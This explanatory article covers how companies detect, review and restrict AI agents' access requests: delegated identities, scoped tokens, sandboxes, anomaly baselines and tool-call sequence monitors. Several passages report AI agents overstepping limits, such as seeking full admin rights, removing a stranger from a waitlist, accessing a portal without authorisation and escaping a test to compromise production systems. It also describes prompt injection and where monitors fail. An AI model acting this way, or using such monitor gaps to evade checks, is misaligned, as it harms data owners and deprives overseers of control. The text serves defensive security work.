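# Detecting unusual access requests by AI agents in company systems, reviewing them, and keeping data from leaving

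## What an agent's access request is and why companies check it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by operating software and has some freedom to choose its own steps. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, investigate security alerts and prepare documents. To do this work, agents need real credentials for files, databases, internal services and the web. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that decide and act "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". If nobody watches each step, the company needs another way to stop the steps it would not have allowed.

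An agent acts through tool calls. The model writes a request in a set format, such as a request to run a query, load a page or execute a command. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which uses it in the next step. A single task may involve dozens of these rounds. An access request is either a tool call that would let the agent reach data or a system, or a request for a permission the agent does not yet have.

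Company systems normally apply two checks to any access request, whoever makes it. Authentication establishes who or what is asking, usually from a password, key or token. Authorisation establishes whether the requester has permission for the requested action. A salesperson who logs in with her own password passes authentication, but the payroll database still refuses her request because nobody gave her permission to read it.

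### Agents, employees and service accounts

Companies designed these checks around employees and service accounts. An employee's permissions depend on their job, and a manager reviews them from time to time. The employee also knows many of the unwritten rules about what the company would tolerate. A service account is an identity for a program, such as one that backs up the sales database every night. Its needs hardly change, so an administrator can list them once and treat anything else as a fault.

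An agent takes instructions in ordinary language, as an employee does, and works at the speed of a program, but it lacks an employee's sense of limits and a backup program's fixed routine. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant did two things that most human assistants would have known not to do, even without a written rule. It reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it.

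NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, makes a similar point about company systems: agents with broad access can try several routes to a goal and end up using tools or data that nobody expected, sometimes deleting whole datasets. The traditional answer is least privilege, which means giving an identity only the permissions its task needs. Setting those permissions takes an afternoon for the backup program, but it is much harder for an agent, whose needs depend on what somebody asks it to do tomorrow. Booth and colleagues list how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict the required actions among their open questions.

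Many agents work with delegated access, which they use on behalf of a named person. Others serve whole departments through one shared set of credentials. In an article it contributed to The Hacker News, Wing Security says that these shared agents' permissions often exceed those of any single user, and that the agents frequently have no clear owner. Wing sells software for tracking what agents can reach, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its description is plausible because broad shared access is the quickest way to make one agent useful to everybody.

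### A sales agent requests the whole customer table

Suppose an account manager asks an AI sales agent for a renewal summary of one customer, whose contract ends next month. The agent has access to the customer database through the account manager's permissions. It reads the customer's contract and recent support tickets. Then it requests the whole customer table, which includes every client's contacts, prices and renewal dates. After that, it opens an outside website.

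Both requests could be harmless. A good renewal summary might compare this customer's price with what similar customers pay, and the website might be the customer's own news page. But stealing a customer list would also involve fetching everything and then contacting an outside address. Security staff call the unauthorised movement of data out of an organisation exfiltration, and loading an ordinary web page can be enough to do it.

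Authentication does not help, because the agent's credential is genuine. Authorisation may not help either. If account managers cover for one another during holidays, their role probably allows them, and the agent acting for one of them, to read every row of the table.

### Why valid credentials are not enough

This weakness is much older than language models. Norm Hardy, a computer architect, named it in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, using a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. In his account, the company's compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run) recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so staff gave it permission to write to that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating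 system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence for the system directory and the permissions of the user who started it, and could not specify which one it was using for each file. Adding more conditions to the rules did not help much. The last time he wrote out the requirements for a program to open a file, they took fourteen logical operators. He preferred to use capabilities. A capability is a reference that identifies one file and permits its holder to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have the compiler write debugging output there.

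An agent with broad credentials is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. Another Wing Security article in The Hacker News gives the example of a new hire with deliberately narrow permissions who asks a shared marketing agent to analyse why customers leave. The agent returns sensitive records that he could not have opened himself. Every permission worked as configured, and the log attributes the query to the agent without naming him. Cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom included a confused-deputy scenario in their joint guidance of May 2026. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports their warning that audit logs may look legitimate in such a case.

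Language models add a difficulty that Hardy did not face. A model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them, so a sentence in a document can act as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argues that engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but can only reduce the risk from a model. He advises concentrating on fixed limits on what the system can do, on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes misdirect it. The claim that the problem will never be fully fixed is a strong forecast about a young technology, and he hedges it himself, but a company choosing its controls today has little reason to assume he is wrong.

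### Four causes of a harmful request

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 post by the AI developer Anthropic, sorts harmful actions by cause. The post describes a system that reviews the actions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The categories come from a company describing its own product, but they also work well outside programming.

An overeager action serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Overeager actions are hard to spot because they look like competent problem-solving.

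An agent makes an honest mistake when it acts on a wrong belief about what its action will affect. For example, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to a colleague.

In a prompt injection, someone redirects an agent from its user's task by hiding instructions in content the agent reads. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint government guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), gives the example of a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

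The remaining cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. For example, an agent might store a spare credential to keep its access after the task ends. In March Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) describes two serious incidents that followed within months. In June an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government statistics portal, including non-public files. In July agents broke out of a controlled test with reduced safeguards and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither incident necessarily means that a model had a goal of its own, and the portal case in particular seems more like a research task that went too far.

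Any of the four causes could have produced the sales agent's query. The agent might have looked for price comparisons that nobody requested, or left out the filter that limits the query to one customer. A support ticket might have contained planted instructions. The query's text would be the same each time, so Anthropic treats blocking the action as the defence in all four cases. The cause matters afterwards because a missing filter needs a corrected query, whereas a planted instruction means somebody is attacking the company and may try again through another ticket.

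### The steps a request can pass through

Seven kinds of check or record can apply to the sales agent's requests. A company need not use all of them, and the order varies.

1. A permission check compares the agent's credential with what that identity may reach. Some permissions expire when the task does. The sales agent passes, since account managers may read the whole table.
2. Fixed rules compare the request with written conditions, such as a maximum number of rows per query or a list of approved websites. The same request always gets the same result.
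3. An anomaly score is a number for how far the request departs from a baseline, which is a record or model of the agent's normal behaviour. If the agent has fetched one customer at a time for months, the full table scores high.
4. An automated reviewer, a separate model, approves or blocks the request before it runs. It can compare "a renewal summary of one customer" with a query for all of them.
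5. A human reviewer can do the same with more knowledge of the business, though attention falls as the prompts pile up.
6. A check on outgoing data inspects what the agent is about to send to the outside website and can block it or remove the customer details.
7. A log keeps the user's instructions, the tool calls and their results. It stops nothing by itself, but without it nobody can work out later what happened.

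Checks that need little computation tend to come first. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode uses fixed rules to allow read-only tools and edits inside the project folder, and has a model review the rest, including shell commands and web requests.

### Counting a check's mistakes

Any check that can block a request can fail by stopping harmless work or by letting a harmful request through. The invented counts below show how testers measure both kinds of failure for a reviewer that handled 10,050 requests, 50 of them harmful.

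| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless requests | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Total | 145 | 9,905 | 10,050 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer flags, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful requests that it catches, 45 out of 50, or 90%. Some testers instead report the false negative rate, the share of harmful requests that it misses, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, 45 out of 145, or 31%.

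So a reviewer with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate is still wrong in more than two thirds of its alarms. The reason is that harmful requests are rare. If b is the share of all requests that are harmful, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

If the same reviewer sees only 5 harmful requests among the 10,000 harmless ones, precision drops to about 4%, so whoever handles the alarms would open about 23 for each real problem.

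Published tests often omit precision, and readers cannot always calculate it from the results. Anthropic, for example, measured false positives on its employees' ordinary traffic and false negatives on separate collections of harmful actions. This is a sensible way to gather enough harmful cases, but the tester then chooses the mix of harmful and harmless requests, so that mix does not show how many alarms would be false in a real company.

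### How much authority companies have already given to agents

Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (October 2026) covers a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, which suggests that agents' authority has grown quickly. Seventy per cent of respondents said they let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Three in four had at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter reported an agent that connected to a system without security approval, and similar shares reported one that accessed data it should not have or took an action nobody had approved.

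Help Net Security does not name the survey's sponsor, but its only commentator is Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, so Illumio presumably sponsored it. Illumio sells software that restricts which systems can connect to each other, and "security problem or warning sign" is a broad category, so the three-in-four figure deserves some caution.

The answers about oversight are more informative, because respondents had reason to overstate it. While 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. A separate survey by Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor, similarly found that 40% of organisations had at some point been unable to reconstruct what an agent did, and that 53% of engineers recorded agents' actions under their own identities (Help Net Security, *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*, 2026).

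In a survey of 600 security chiefs by the vendor Trellix, careless and malicious insiders together accounted for an average of 72% of insider incidents, and AI or other autonomous systems for 28%. The 28% is still a large share for software that many of these companies adopted recently.

Most respondents in the 1,100-person survey agreed that limiting what AI can reach matters more than predicting every threat. But when asked for their two main controls, only about a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, the lowest share of any option. Nandakumara's explanation is that companies find it hard to say in advance what a new agent should be allowed to do, so they put off restricting it until they understand it better, and then seldom do so.

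## Agent identities, fixed rules and permissions that expire

The sales agent needs a credential before it can request anything. The choice of credential determines how much the company can restrict the agent, and how much anyone can work out afterwards if the customer table leaks.

### Borrowed, shared and separate identities

The quickest way to give the agent access is to let it use the account manager's login. The database then records every query under her name, so an investigator cannot tell from the log whether she or the agent fetched the table. Monitoring software also struggles to tell them apart, because the account's history mixes her habits with the agent's. The agent also gets all her old permissions. IT leaders told the security company Delinea that they used a person's existing permissions to limit an agent. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after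 their work is done* points out that those permissions may include privileges the employee has collected over years and the task does not need.

A company can instead give its agents a shared service account. The log then shows whether a query came from an agent or an employee, but not who gave the agent its task. If forty account managers use the same service account, one manager's unusual request is hard to spot among the others' ordinary ones. The account also needs enough permissions for all forty, as with the shared marketing agent described earlier.

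The third arrangement gives each agent its own identity and links it to the person it is working for, so the log records both names. An investigator can list everything this agent did for anybody, or everything any agent did for this account manager, and an administrator can switch off the agent without locking her out of her account. This is the best of the three arrangements for later detection. The log still does not show whether she wanted the query, because an instruction planted in a support ticket would leave the same two names.

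### How a token can carry two names

Companies can build the linked arrangement with OAuth, a family of standards that lets a program use another system on a person's behalf without learning their password. The program obtains a token from an authorisation server and presents it with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a way to trade one token for another, and it distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the receiving system cannot tell the agent from the user, whereas in delegation the agent keeps its own identity and openly acts for the user.

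For the sales agent, delegation would work as follows.

1. The agent sends the authorisation server two tokens, one that represents the account manager and one that represents the agent. It can also name the system it wants to reach.
2. The server checks both tokens and its own policy. The account manager's token may include an entry that names who is allowed to act for her.
3. The server issues a new token with both identities in it.
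4. The agent presents the new token to the customer database, which can apply rules to the pair and log them both.

The important part of the new token is short enough to read. In the standard's own example, an administrator acts for a user:

```
"sub": "user@example.com",
"act": { "sub": "admin@example.com" }
```

The first line identifies the subject, whose rights are in use, and the second identifies the actor. The sales agent's token would have the account manager in the first line and the agent in the second. The full example also specifies which system should accept the token and the 100-second period in which it is valid.

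The agent's own token is optional in the request. If the agent's software leaves it out, the server can only issue an impersonation token, and the database again logs only one name. A company that has adopted Token Exchange may therefore still have a logging problem.

Agent identities are harder to track when one agent passes part of a task to another. The standard allows a token to list earlier actors inside the current actor's entry, but the receiving system must ignore them when deciding on access. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard also lacks common rules for preserving and checking this list over several exchanges. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) identifies a more basic gap in existing specifications, which have no consistent way to represent delegated actors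 in different kinds of token or to mark each actor's type. Both documents are drafts that propose solutions, so for now two products can support the same standard and still record agents differently.

### Permission for one action on one customer

Knowing who is asking does not limit what they can ask for. OAuth permissions usually take the form of a scope, a short label such as "read customers", which makes no distinction between one customer and all of them. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, add a structured description that can be much more specific, such as a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant. A request to read one customer's contacts could look like this:

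```
"type": "customer_information",
"actions": ["read"],
"datatypes": ["contacts"],
"identifier": "customer-1042"
```

The first three lines follow an example in the standard. The last line uses one of the standard's common fields, with an invented customer number. The renewal summary would need similar entries for the contract and the support tickets. With a token limited to those entries, the sales agent's request for the whole table would fail at the permission check, so no reviewer would have to notice it later. Such a token is close to the capabilities Hardy wanted for his compiler.

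An entry in this format grants every combination of the values it lists, so an entry that lists "read" and "write" alongside "contacts" and "photos" grants all four combinations. A program that should read contacts and change only photos needs two separate entries. The format also has no standard way to decide whether a new request covers more access than an old one, because each system defines its own fields. Lodderstedt and colleagues leave that comparison to whoever designs the system.

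The bigger difficulty is deciding what to put in the request, which is the open question about least privilege that NIST raised. If the agent writes its own request, an agent that has strayed from its task can ask for every customer's records, and the person approving the request has to notice. A safer design has ordinary software fill in the customer number from the record the account manager has open. That works well for renewal summaries, but less well for a task like "find out why customers are leaving", where nobody knows at the start which records matter.

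### Just-in-time access and gateways

Most permissions last much longer than the tasks that need them. With just-in-time access, the company grants a permission when the agent needs it and sets it to expire soon afterwards. Biometric Update's *Pressure to adopt AI has led to critical security gaps for enterprises* quotes Nancy Wang of 1Password, which sells credential-management software, who argues for granting access this way for one action at a time. Each action would have a short-lived identity and a record in one audit trail.

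One way to put this into practice is an access gateway, a program that handles every call between agents and company systems. The agent never holds the database password. When the sales agent sends a query, the gateway checks which agent it is, whom it is working for, whether the permission is still valid and whether the query satisfies the company's rules. If so, the gateway attaches a short-lived credential, forwards the query and logs it. Because the gateway checks every call, not only the login, an administrator who withdraws a permission can stop the agent's next query. This fails if the agent has another route to the database, such as a password left in a configuration file.

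Short lifetimes also offer limited protection. In one example from Jones and colleagues, a token expires after 60 seconds, which could easily be long enough to copy a customer table. Expiry mainly limits the damage from stolen or forgotten credentials. Limiting what an agent does during its task requires narrow permissions as well.

*Uncovering the Hidden Risks of the AI Race* (Delinea, 2026), a survey of over 2,000 IT decision-makers whose organisations use or are testing AI, found that 59% lacked a workable alternative to permanent privileged access for agents and other software identities. In a smaller survey of over 200 US security leaders by the access-management vendor Teleport, organisations whose AI systems had excessive permissions reported a 76% incident rate, against 17% for those that enforced least privilege (Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher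 Incident Rates*). The rate was 67% for heavy users of long-lived credentials, such as passwords and API keys, and 47% for light users.

Broader permissions plausibly lead to more incidents, since they give an agent more ways to cause an accident, but the size of the gap is much less reliable. Companies that grant broad access may also run more agents and use them for riskier work, and Teleport sells tools for restricting access. A company that tightens its permissions therefore can't count on its incidents falling by a factor of 4.5.

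### Allowlists, denylists and sandboxes

Fixed rules are often written as lists. An allowlist contains what an agent may do, and the software refuses everything else, whereas a denylist contains only what the software should refuse. A denylist interrupts less work, but whoever writes one has to foresee every harmful request and every form it could take. For example, a rule that blocks one command for deleting a folder doesn't stop an agent from deleting it another way.

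Allowlists are safer as long as their entries are narrow, but it is easy to write one that is too broad. Suppose a developer is tired of approving test scripts and sets her coding agent's software to allow any command that begins with "python". The rule checks only the first word, so the rest of the command can be any Python program, including one that deletes files, reads stored passwords or sends data to another computer. The program can also run any command she deliberately left off the list, so the list no longer restricts the agent much.

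Claude Code's auto mode sets aside broad rules like this when a user switches it on. Anthropic lists unrestricted access to the command line, wildcard rules for Python and similar languages, and the "run" commands of package managers, which execute scripts that a project defines. Many users had added these rules for convenience while approving other actions by hand. If auto mode kept them, the most dangerous commands would skip the automated reviewer. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, stay in force. The list of overly broad rules is a kind of denylist, so somebody has to think of each entry, and Anthropic admits that it will inevitably be incomplete.

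A sandbox restricts the files, commands and network addresses a program can use while it runs, no matter how the agent worded the command that started it. A Python script with no network access cannot send out a customer list, even if the allowlist permits any Python command. This makes a sandbox useful alongside broad rules, but it takes more upkeep. Anthropic says that someone has to configure each new capability, and that tasks that need the network or the host computer break the isolation. An agent that has to consult outside websites therefore needs finer controls, such as the website allowlists covered later.

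For the sales agent, a limit of 100 rows per query would stop the request for the whole table. It would not stop a long series of smaller requests, so the company would want a limit per task too. Either limit would also block the account manager who really wants a comparison with every similar customer. Fixed rules cannot take her purpose into account, so companies add the anomaly scores and reviewers described in the next sections.

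### Why a withdrawn permission may still work

Expiry is the simplest way to end a permission, because nobody has to remember to do anything. An administrator, or software reacting to a warning, can end it early by revoking the token at the authorisation server. How soon this takes effect depends on how the system receiving the token checks it. If the customer database checks each token with the server, the agent's next query fails. Many systems instead check the token's signature and expiry time themselves, which is faster but doesn't detect revocation. If an administrator revokes a one-hour token after ten minutes, the agent can keep using it with such a system for another fifty minutes.

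Token Exchange can add a further gap, because an administrator could cancel the account manager's original token while the one the agent obtained with it continues to work. The exchange does not closely link the two tokens, and Jones and colleagues leave each implementation to decide whether revoking the old token also revokes the new one.

The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, a specification from the OpenID Foundation, defines messages that one system can send to notify others of a change, such as an administrator ending a session or a user replacing a credential. The company's login service could send such a message to the customer database, which could then disconnect the agent without waiting for its token to expire. This requires both systems to support the messages and the database to act on them.

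An agent may keep working after its credential expires or is revoked. Some systems check a credential only when a connection opens, so connections that are already open stay open. Programs that the agent has started can also continue running, and the agent retains whatever it has already read. Help Net Security reports that some organisations can revoke credentials immediately but need more time to end the session. In an emergency, the company therefore has to revoke the credential, close the agent's connections and stop its process.

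Sometimes nobody tries to withdraw an agent's permission. Delinea (2026) surveyed 1,000 senior finance leaders in the US and UK for its *Application Access Governance Report* and found that a "sizable share" of the organisations using AI had agents that kept operating after the person who deployed them had left. Companies normally have a routine for closing an employee's accounts when she leaves. That routine also needs to cover agents with their own identities, so each of these agents needs a named owner.

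### How many companies enforce their rules

The best recent figures on enforcement come from another Delinea survey, *The AI Enforcement Gap*, published in September 2026 (Delinea, 2026). It covered 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries, all at organisations that use AI and have at least 500 employees. The survey finds a lack of access authorisation at the moment of each action, which Delinea sells software to provide.

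Almost every organisation (99.7%) had a formal policy on what data AI could access. Only about 51% checked access against that policy in real time, and 42% had no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ended. Enforcement was weakest in the systems that build and deploy software, where coding agents do much of their work.

Among the IT leaders, 87% said that an AI tool or agent had accessed sensitive data beyond its intended scope in the past year. Fewer than one in five organisations detected the latest case as it happened, and 55% took a day or longer. These detection figures are probably too favourable, because respondents could only describe cases that somebody eventually discovered. Slow detection makes real-time checks more valuable, because being able to revoke a token in seconds helps little if a company takes a day to notice the problem. Only 36% of IT leaders could always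 trace sensitive access by AI to the person who authorised it, as one would expect where agents use borrowed or shared accounts.

### Agents that nobody registered

All these controls depend on the company knowing about the agent. In the same survey, 76% of employees said they had bypassed the required approval process for using AI. An employee can install a coding agent on her laptop, or write a short script that sends questions to a language model and carries out the commands it returns. The agent then works through her login, so the company has the borrowed-account arrangement without having chosen it. The agent has no identity of its own, no token identifies it, and it does not have to go through the gateway.

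In *Detecting Shadow AI*, a November paper, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested whether software on the laptop can find such agents. They wrote an open-source Windows program, Agent Detector, and evaluated it themselves. An agent keeps contacting a remote service and runs commands in between, but so does a program that installs software packages. Canale and Soulis call an ordinary program a "behavioural twin" if it behaves exactly like an agent but communicates with a service unrelated to AI. A detector that considers only behaviour must flag both or miss both. Agent Detector therefore also tries to identify the remote service, using a catalogue of 184 entries for language-model services, and combines this with other evidence, such as whether the program runs commands.

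The test used 12 synthetic agents, most of which contacted real model services with invalid keys and ran harmless commands. It also included nine harmless workloads, three of them behavioural twins. Canale and Soulis ran everything five times on one Windows laptop and compared their program with three simpler detectors. A detection counts in the table if it occurred in most of the five runs.

| Detector | Agents caught (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) |
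|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| Script interpreter with a web connection that runs commands | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with a web connection that runs commands | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a routine package installation. This supports the paper's main argument that such simple behaviour is not enough.

Agent Detector's perfect score deserves less weight. The program caught two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs, and it caught 11 agents when Canale and Soulis repeated the test with administrator rights. They had also corrected two faults that the test revealed, and they acknowledge that five of the cases therefore no longer show how the program handles something new. With only nine harmless workloads, zero false alarms is statistically compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to about a third.

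Timing is a more serious limitation. In the test, scans began seconds after each agent started, whereas in normal use the program scans once an hour. Some model providers share network addresses with unrelated websites, and Agent Detector can recognise them only while Windows stores the name that the agent looked up. In a separate trial with four such providers, the program could no longer identify any of the connections after 295 seconds, although the agents stayed connected. It detected another agent, which worked intermittently, in 15 of 40 scans run at random times. It missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a virtual Linux system and one that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary.

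When Agent Detector finds an unregistered agent, it shows the user a notice about the company's AI policy, which she has to acknowledge, but does not block the agent. Canale and Soulis argue that blocking would push users towards personal devices and other places the company cannot see, and that most users act in good faith and may not know a policy exists. As the next step, they propose a silent trial in a real organisation to measure how many unregistered agents there are and how many employees would receive a notice by mistake.

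## Comparing a request with the agent's past behaviour

The company has logged several thousand requests from its sales agent over six months of renewal summaries. In nearly all of them, the agent reads one customer's contract and support tickets during office hours. Fixed rules don't use this history, but an anomaly score compares each new request with a baseline built from it, so nobody has to foresee the specific harmful request. However, the score measures only how unusual a request is, and most unusual requests are harmless.

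### How software builds a baseline

1. An access gateway, or the database itself, logs every request with the agent's identity, the person it is working for, the time and the amount of data returned.
2. Software extracts a few features from each log entry, such as the resource, the action, the volume, the time, the requesting user and the preceding call.
3. It summarises each feature over a past period, for example the last 90 days. For resources the summary is a set of counts, and for volume it is usually an average and a spread.
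4. It scores each new request against these summaries.
5. If the score exceeds a threshold, the request goes to a reviewer or the gateway blocks it.

A request can only be compared with past behaviour that was logged. *AgentSpy* (2026), which presents a monitoring tool of the same name, points out that an agent's own record contains only what the agent reports about itself, so the tool also logs the system calls and network traffic of every program the agent starts. Among runs that had passed all their tests, 18% contained activity unrelated to the task. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), current software for running agents does not keep baselines from one session to the next, so a company has to add this itself.

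With invented values, the sales agent's request for the whole customer table might compare with its history like this:

| Feature | Usual database requests | Request for the whole table |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Customer database | Customer database |
| Action | Read | Read |
| Volume | 20 to 60 rows | 12,000 rows |
| Time | Weekdays, 8:00 to 18:00 | Tuesday, 10:15 |
| Requesting user | An account manager | An account manager |
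| Preceding call | Read a contract or support ticket | Read a support ticket |

Only the volume is unusual, so a company that left volume out of the baseline would give the request a misleadingly low score.

### Scoring rare resources and unusual volumes

A simple score for the resource is the negative logarithm of its estimated probability:

score = −ln[(n + a) / (N + aK)]

Here n is the number of past requests for this resource, N is the number of all past requests, K is the number of resources and a is a smoothing constant. The fraction estimates the probability that the agent's next request is for this resource, and the logarithm turns small probabilities into large scores. Without smoothing, any resource the agent had never used would have a probability of zero and an infinite score, however many requests the agent had made.

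For an agent with 1,000 past requests, 50 resources and a = 1, a resource it has never used has an estimated probability of 1/1,050 and scores 6.96. A resource it has used 200 times has an estimated probability of 201/1,050, or about 19%, and scores 1.65.

Software can calculate the same kind of score for the action, the hour or the user, and add the scores together. The sum treats the features as independent, which can hide a strange combination. For example, if an agent reads the customer database and writes to a test database every day, its first write to the customer database will get low scores for both the resource and the action. Counting combinations solves this, but 50 resources, four actions and 24 hours make 4,800 combinations. An agent with 1,000 past requests has never tried most of them, so many harmless requests will be new.

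A common measure of unusual volume is the number of standard deviations above the agent's average. If the sales agent usually reads 40 rows with a standard deviation of 10, a request for 12,000 rows is 1,196 standard deviations above average, and any sensible threshold would catch it. But a single outlier can distort this measure. If one of the past 1,000 requests was a legitimate export of 12,000 rows, the standard deviation rises from 10 to about 378, and a later request for 1,000 rows is only 2.5 standard deviations above average instead of 96. Using medians or logarithms of the row counts reduces this problem.

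Detection also depends on how finely the software divides the history. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with attacks hidden among about 415,000 log events a day. The original detectors missed some attacks that copied large amounts of data from one system. After Canale added a volume baseline for each user, table and hour, the system caught 29 of 39.

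In the simulation, baselines for individual people, devices and services, which flagged new pairings and unusual volumes, caught 56% of attacks and produced 317 false alarms a day. That is fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 events, but still a lot for a small security team. The simulated company had no AI agents and its logging was ideal, so Canale treats the positive results as best cases.

### How Google scores its employees' access

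Since 2018, Google has compared employees' access with that of their colleagues. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo et al., 2024) describes the system, which Google itself built and tested. The system scores access to documents, database tables and internal services.

FACADE describes a document by the people who have opened it, giving more weight to frequent readers. It describes an employee mainly by their colleagues, meaning the people who share their meetings, code reviews, managers or cost centre. Neural networks convert the two descriptions into lists of numbers, and the anomaly score is the distance between the lists. An employee whose close colleagues regularly open a document gets a low score for opening it, even if they have never opened it before.

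Google had too few real thefts to train such a system on, so it trained FACADE without any. The training software takes real accesses as normal and creates artificial anomalies by pairing one employee's access with the description of a different employee. FACADE learns to tell the real pairs from the artificial ones. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a perfectly trained model of this kind ranks accesses by a quantity called lift:

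lift = P(access | person) / P(access)

Lift is how likely a person with this description is to make the access, divided by how likely anybody is to make it. The lower the lift, the higher the anomaly score. If a chip design accounts for 0.01% of all accesses in the company but 1% of accesses by hardware engineers, the lift for a hardware engineer is 100, so the system would not flag her for opening it. The resource score in the previous example lacks this correction and would treat every rarely used resource as suspicious.

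To test FACADE, 15 employees spent two weeks acting as insiders looking for secrets, such as plans for an unreleased device. Investigators matched 980 log events to these simulated attacks. The highest-scoring one was in the top 0.0003% of all events, which Kantchelian and colleagues report as the false positive rate. But Google logs about 10 billion events a year after removing duplicates, so 0.0003% is roughly 80 events a day.

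Google therefore also ranks people by their combined activity over a week. If analysts had audited the ten highest-ranked people each day, and recognised every attacker they audited, they would have found three or four of the 15 attackers. This is impressive in a company with more than 100,000 employees, but they would still have missed at least 11.

Kantchelian and colleagues say that FACADE does not apply to service accounts or AI agents, which have no meetings or managers, and that how to describe them instead is an open question. One obvious option is to compare an agent with others that do the same job. If each of forty account managers has a sales agent and only one of those agents has ever fetched the whole customer table, that agent stands out even if its own history is short.

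FACADE also ignores a high-scoring event if several employees with similar colleagues did something similar at about the same time, because there is usually a business reason. For internal web services, this reduced the false positive rate needed to find the first attack events by a factor of more than 20. This filter would be riskier to copy for agents because it assumes that compromising several employees is much harder than compromising one. Agents that run on the same model and read the same documents could all go wrong for the same reason, and the filter would then discard the evidence.

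### Learning the normal order of tool calls

The order of an agent's calls can reveal a problem that no single call does. The sales agent is allowed to read customer data and open websites, but it may never have opened an unfamiliar website straight after reading the whole table. The simplest approach is to record which events usually follow each pair of consecutive events and flag any others. In Canale's simulation this caught 58% of attacks, about as many as the other baselines, but with 14,000 false alarms a day. Harmless work can happen in many different orders, so a useful detector has to distinguish suspicious changes in order from harmless ones.

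Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), from the National University of Singapore and the financial technology company Ant Group, tried to solve this problem for AI agents in *TraceAegis*. Their main example is a clinic agent that looks up a patient's symptoms, uses a tool to find which departments to recommend, and fetches a checklist from each department. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, the agent might contact orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. TraceAegis learns from past sessions that both orders are fine.

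1. It takes the tool calls, their inputs and results, and their order from the logs of a gateway. It does not need the agent's prompts or reasoning.
2. It arranges the tools in levels. The symptom lookup comes first and the recommendation second. The departments share the third level because they appear in either order.
3. It divides each session into short units, such as "symptoms, recommendation, orthopaedics" and "symptoms, recommendation, psychiatry".
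4. A language model summarises the conditions for each unit. If knee pain and arm pain have both led to orthopaedics, either one becomes an acceptable reason to go there.
5. For a new session, TraceAegis first looks for units it has never encountered. If there are none, a language model checks whether the conditions fit. A patient with foot pain whom the agent sends to the ear, nose and throat department would fail this check.

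Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal sessions and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal sessions contained an unfamiliar sequence of calls, and the other half had a familiar sequence with something wrong in the content. They compared TraceAegis with the same language models judging the sessions without it.

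| Model | Clinic: precision / recall | Purchasing: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 94% / 78% | 95% / 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with TraceAegis | 97% / 96% | 93% / 93% |
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 98% / 78% | 96% / 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B with TraceAegis | 93% / 97% | 94% / 93% |
| Gemma-3-27B alone | 59% / 76% | 98% / 35% |
| Gemma-3-27B with TraceAegis | 72% / 93% | 77% / 71% |

TraceAegis raised recall in every case but sometimes lowered precision. For the purchasing agent, it caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with each of five models, but only 64 to 130 of the 150 familiar sequences with the wrong content, depending on the model.

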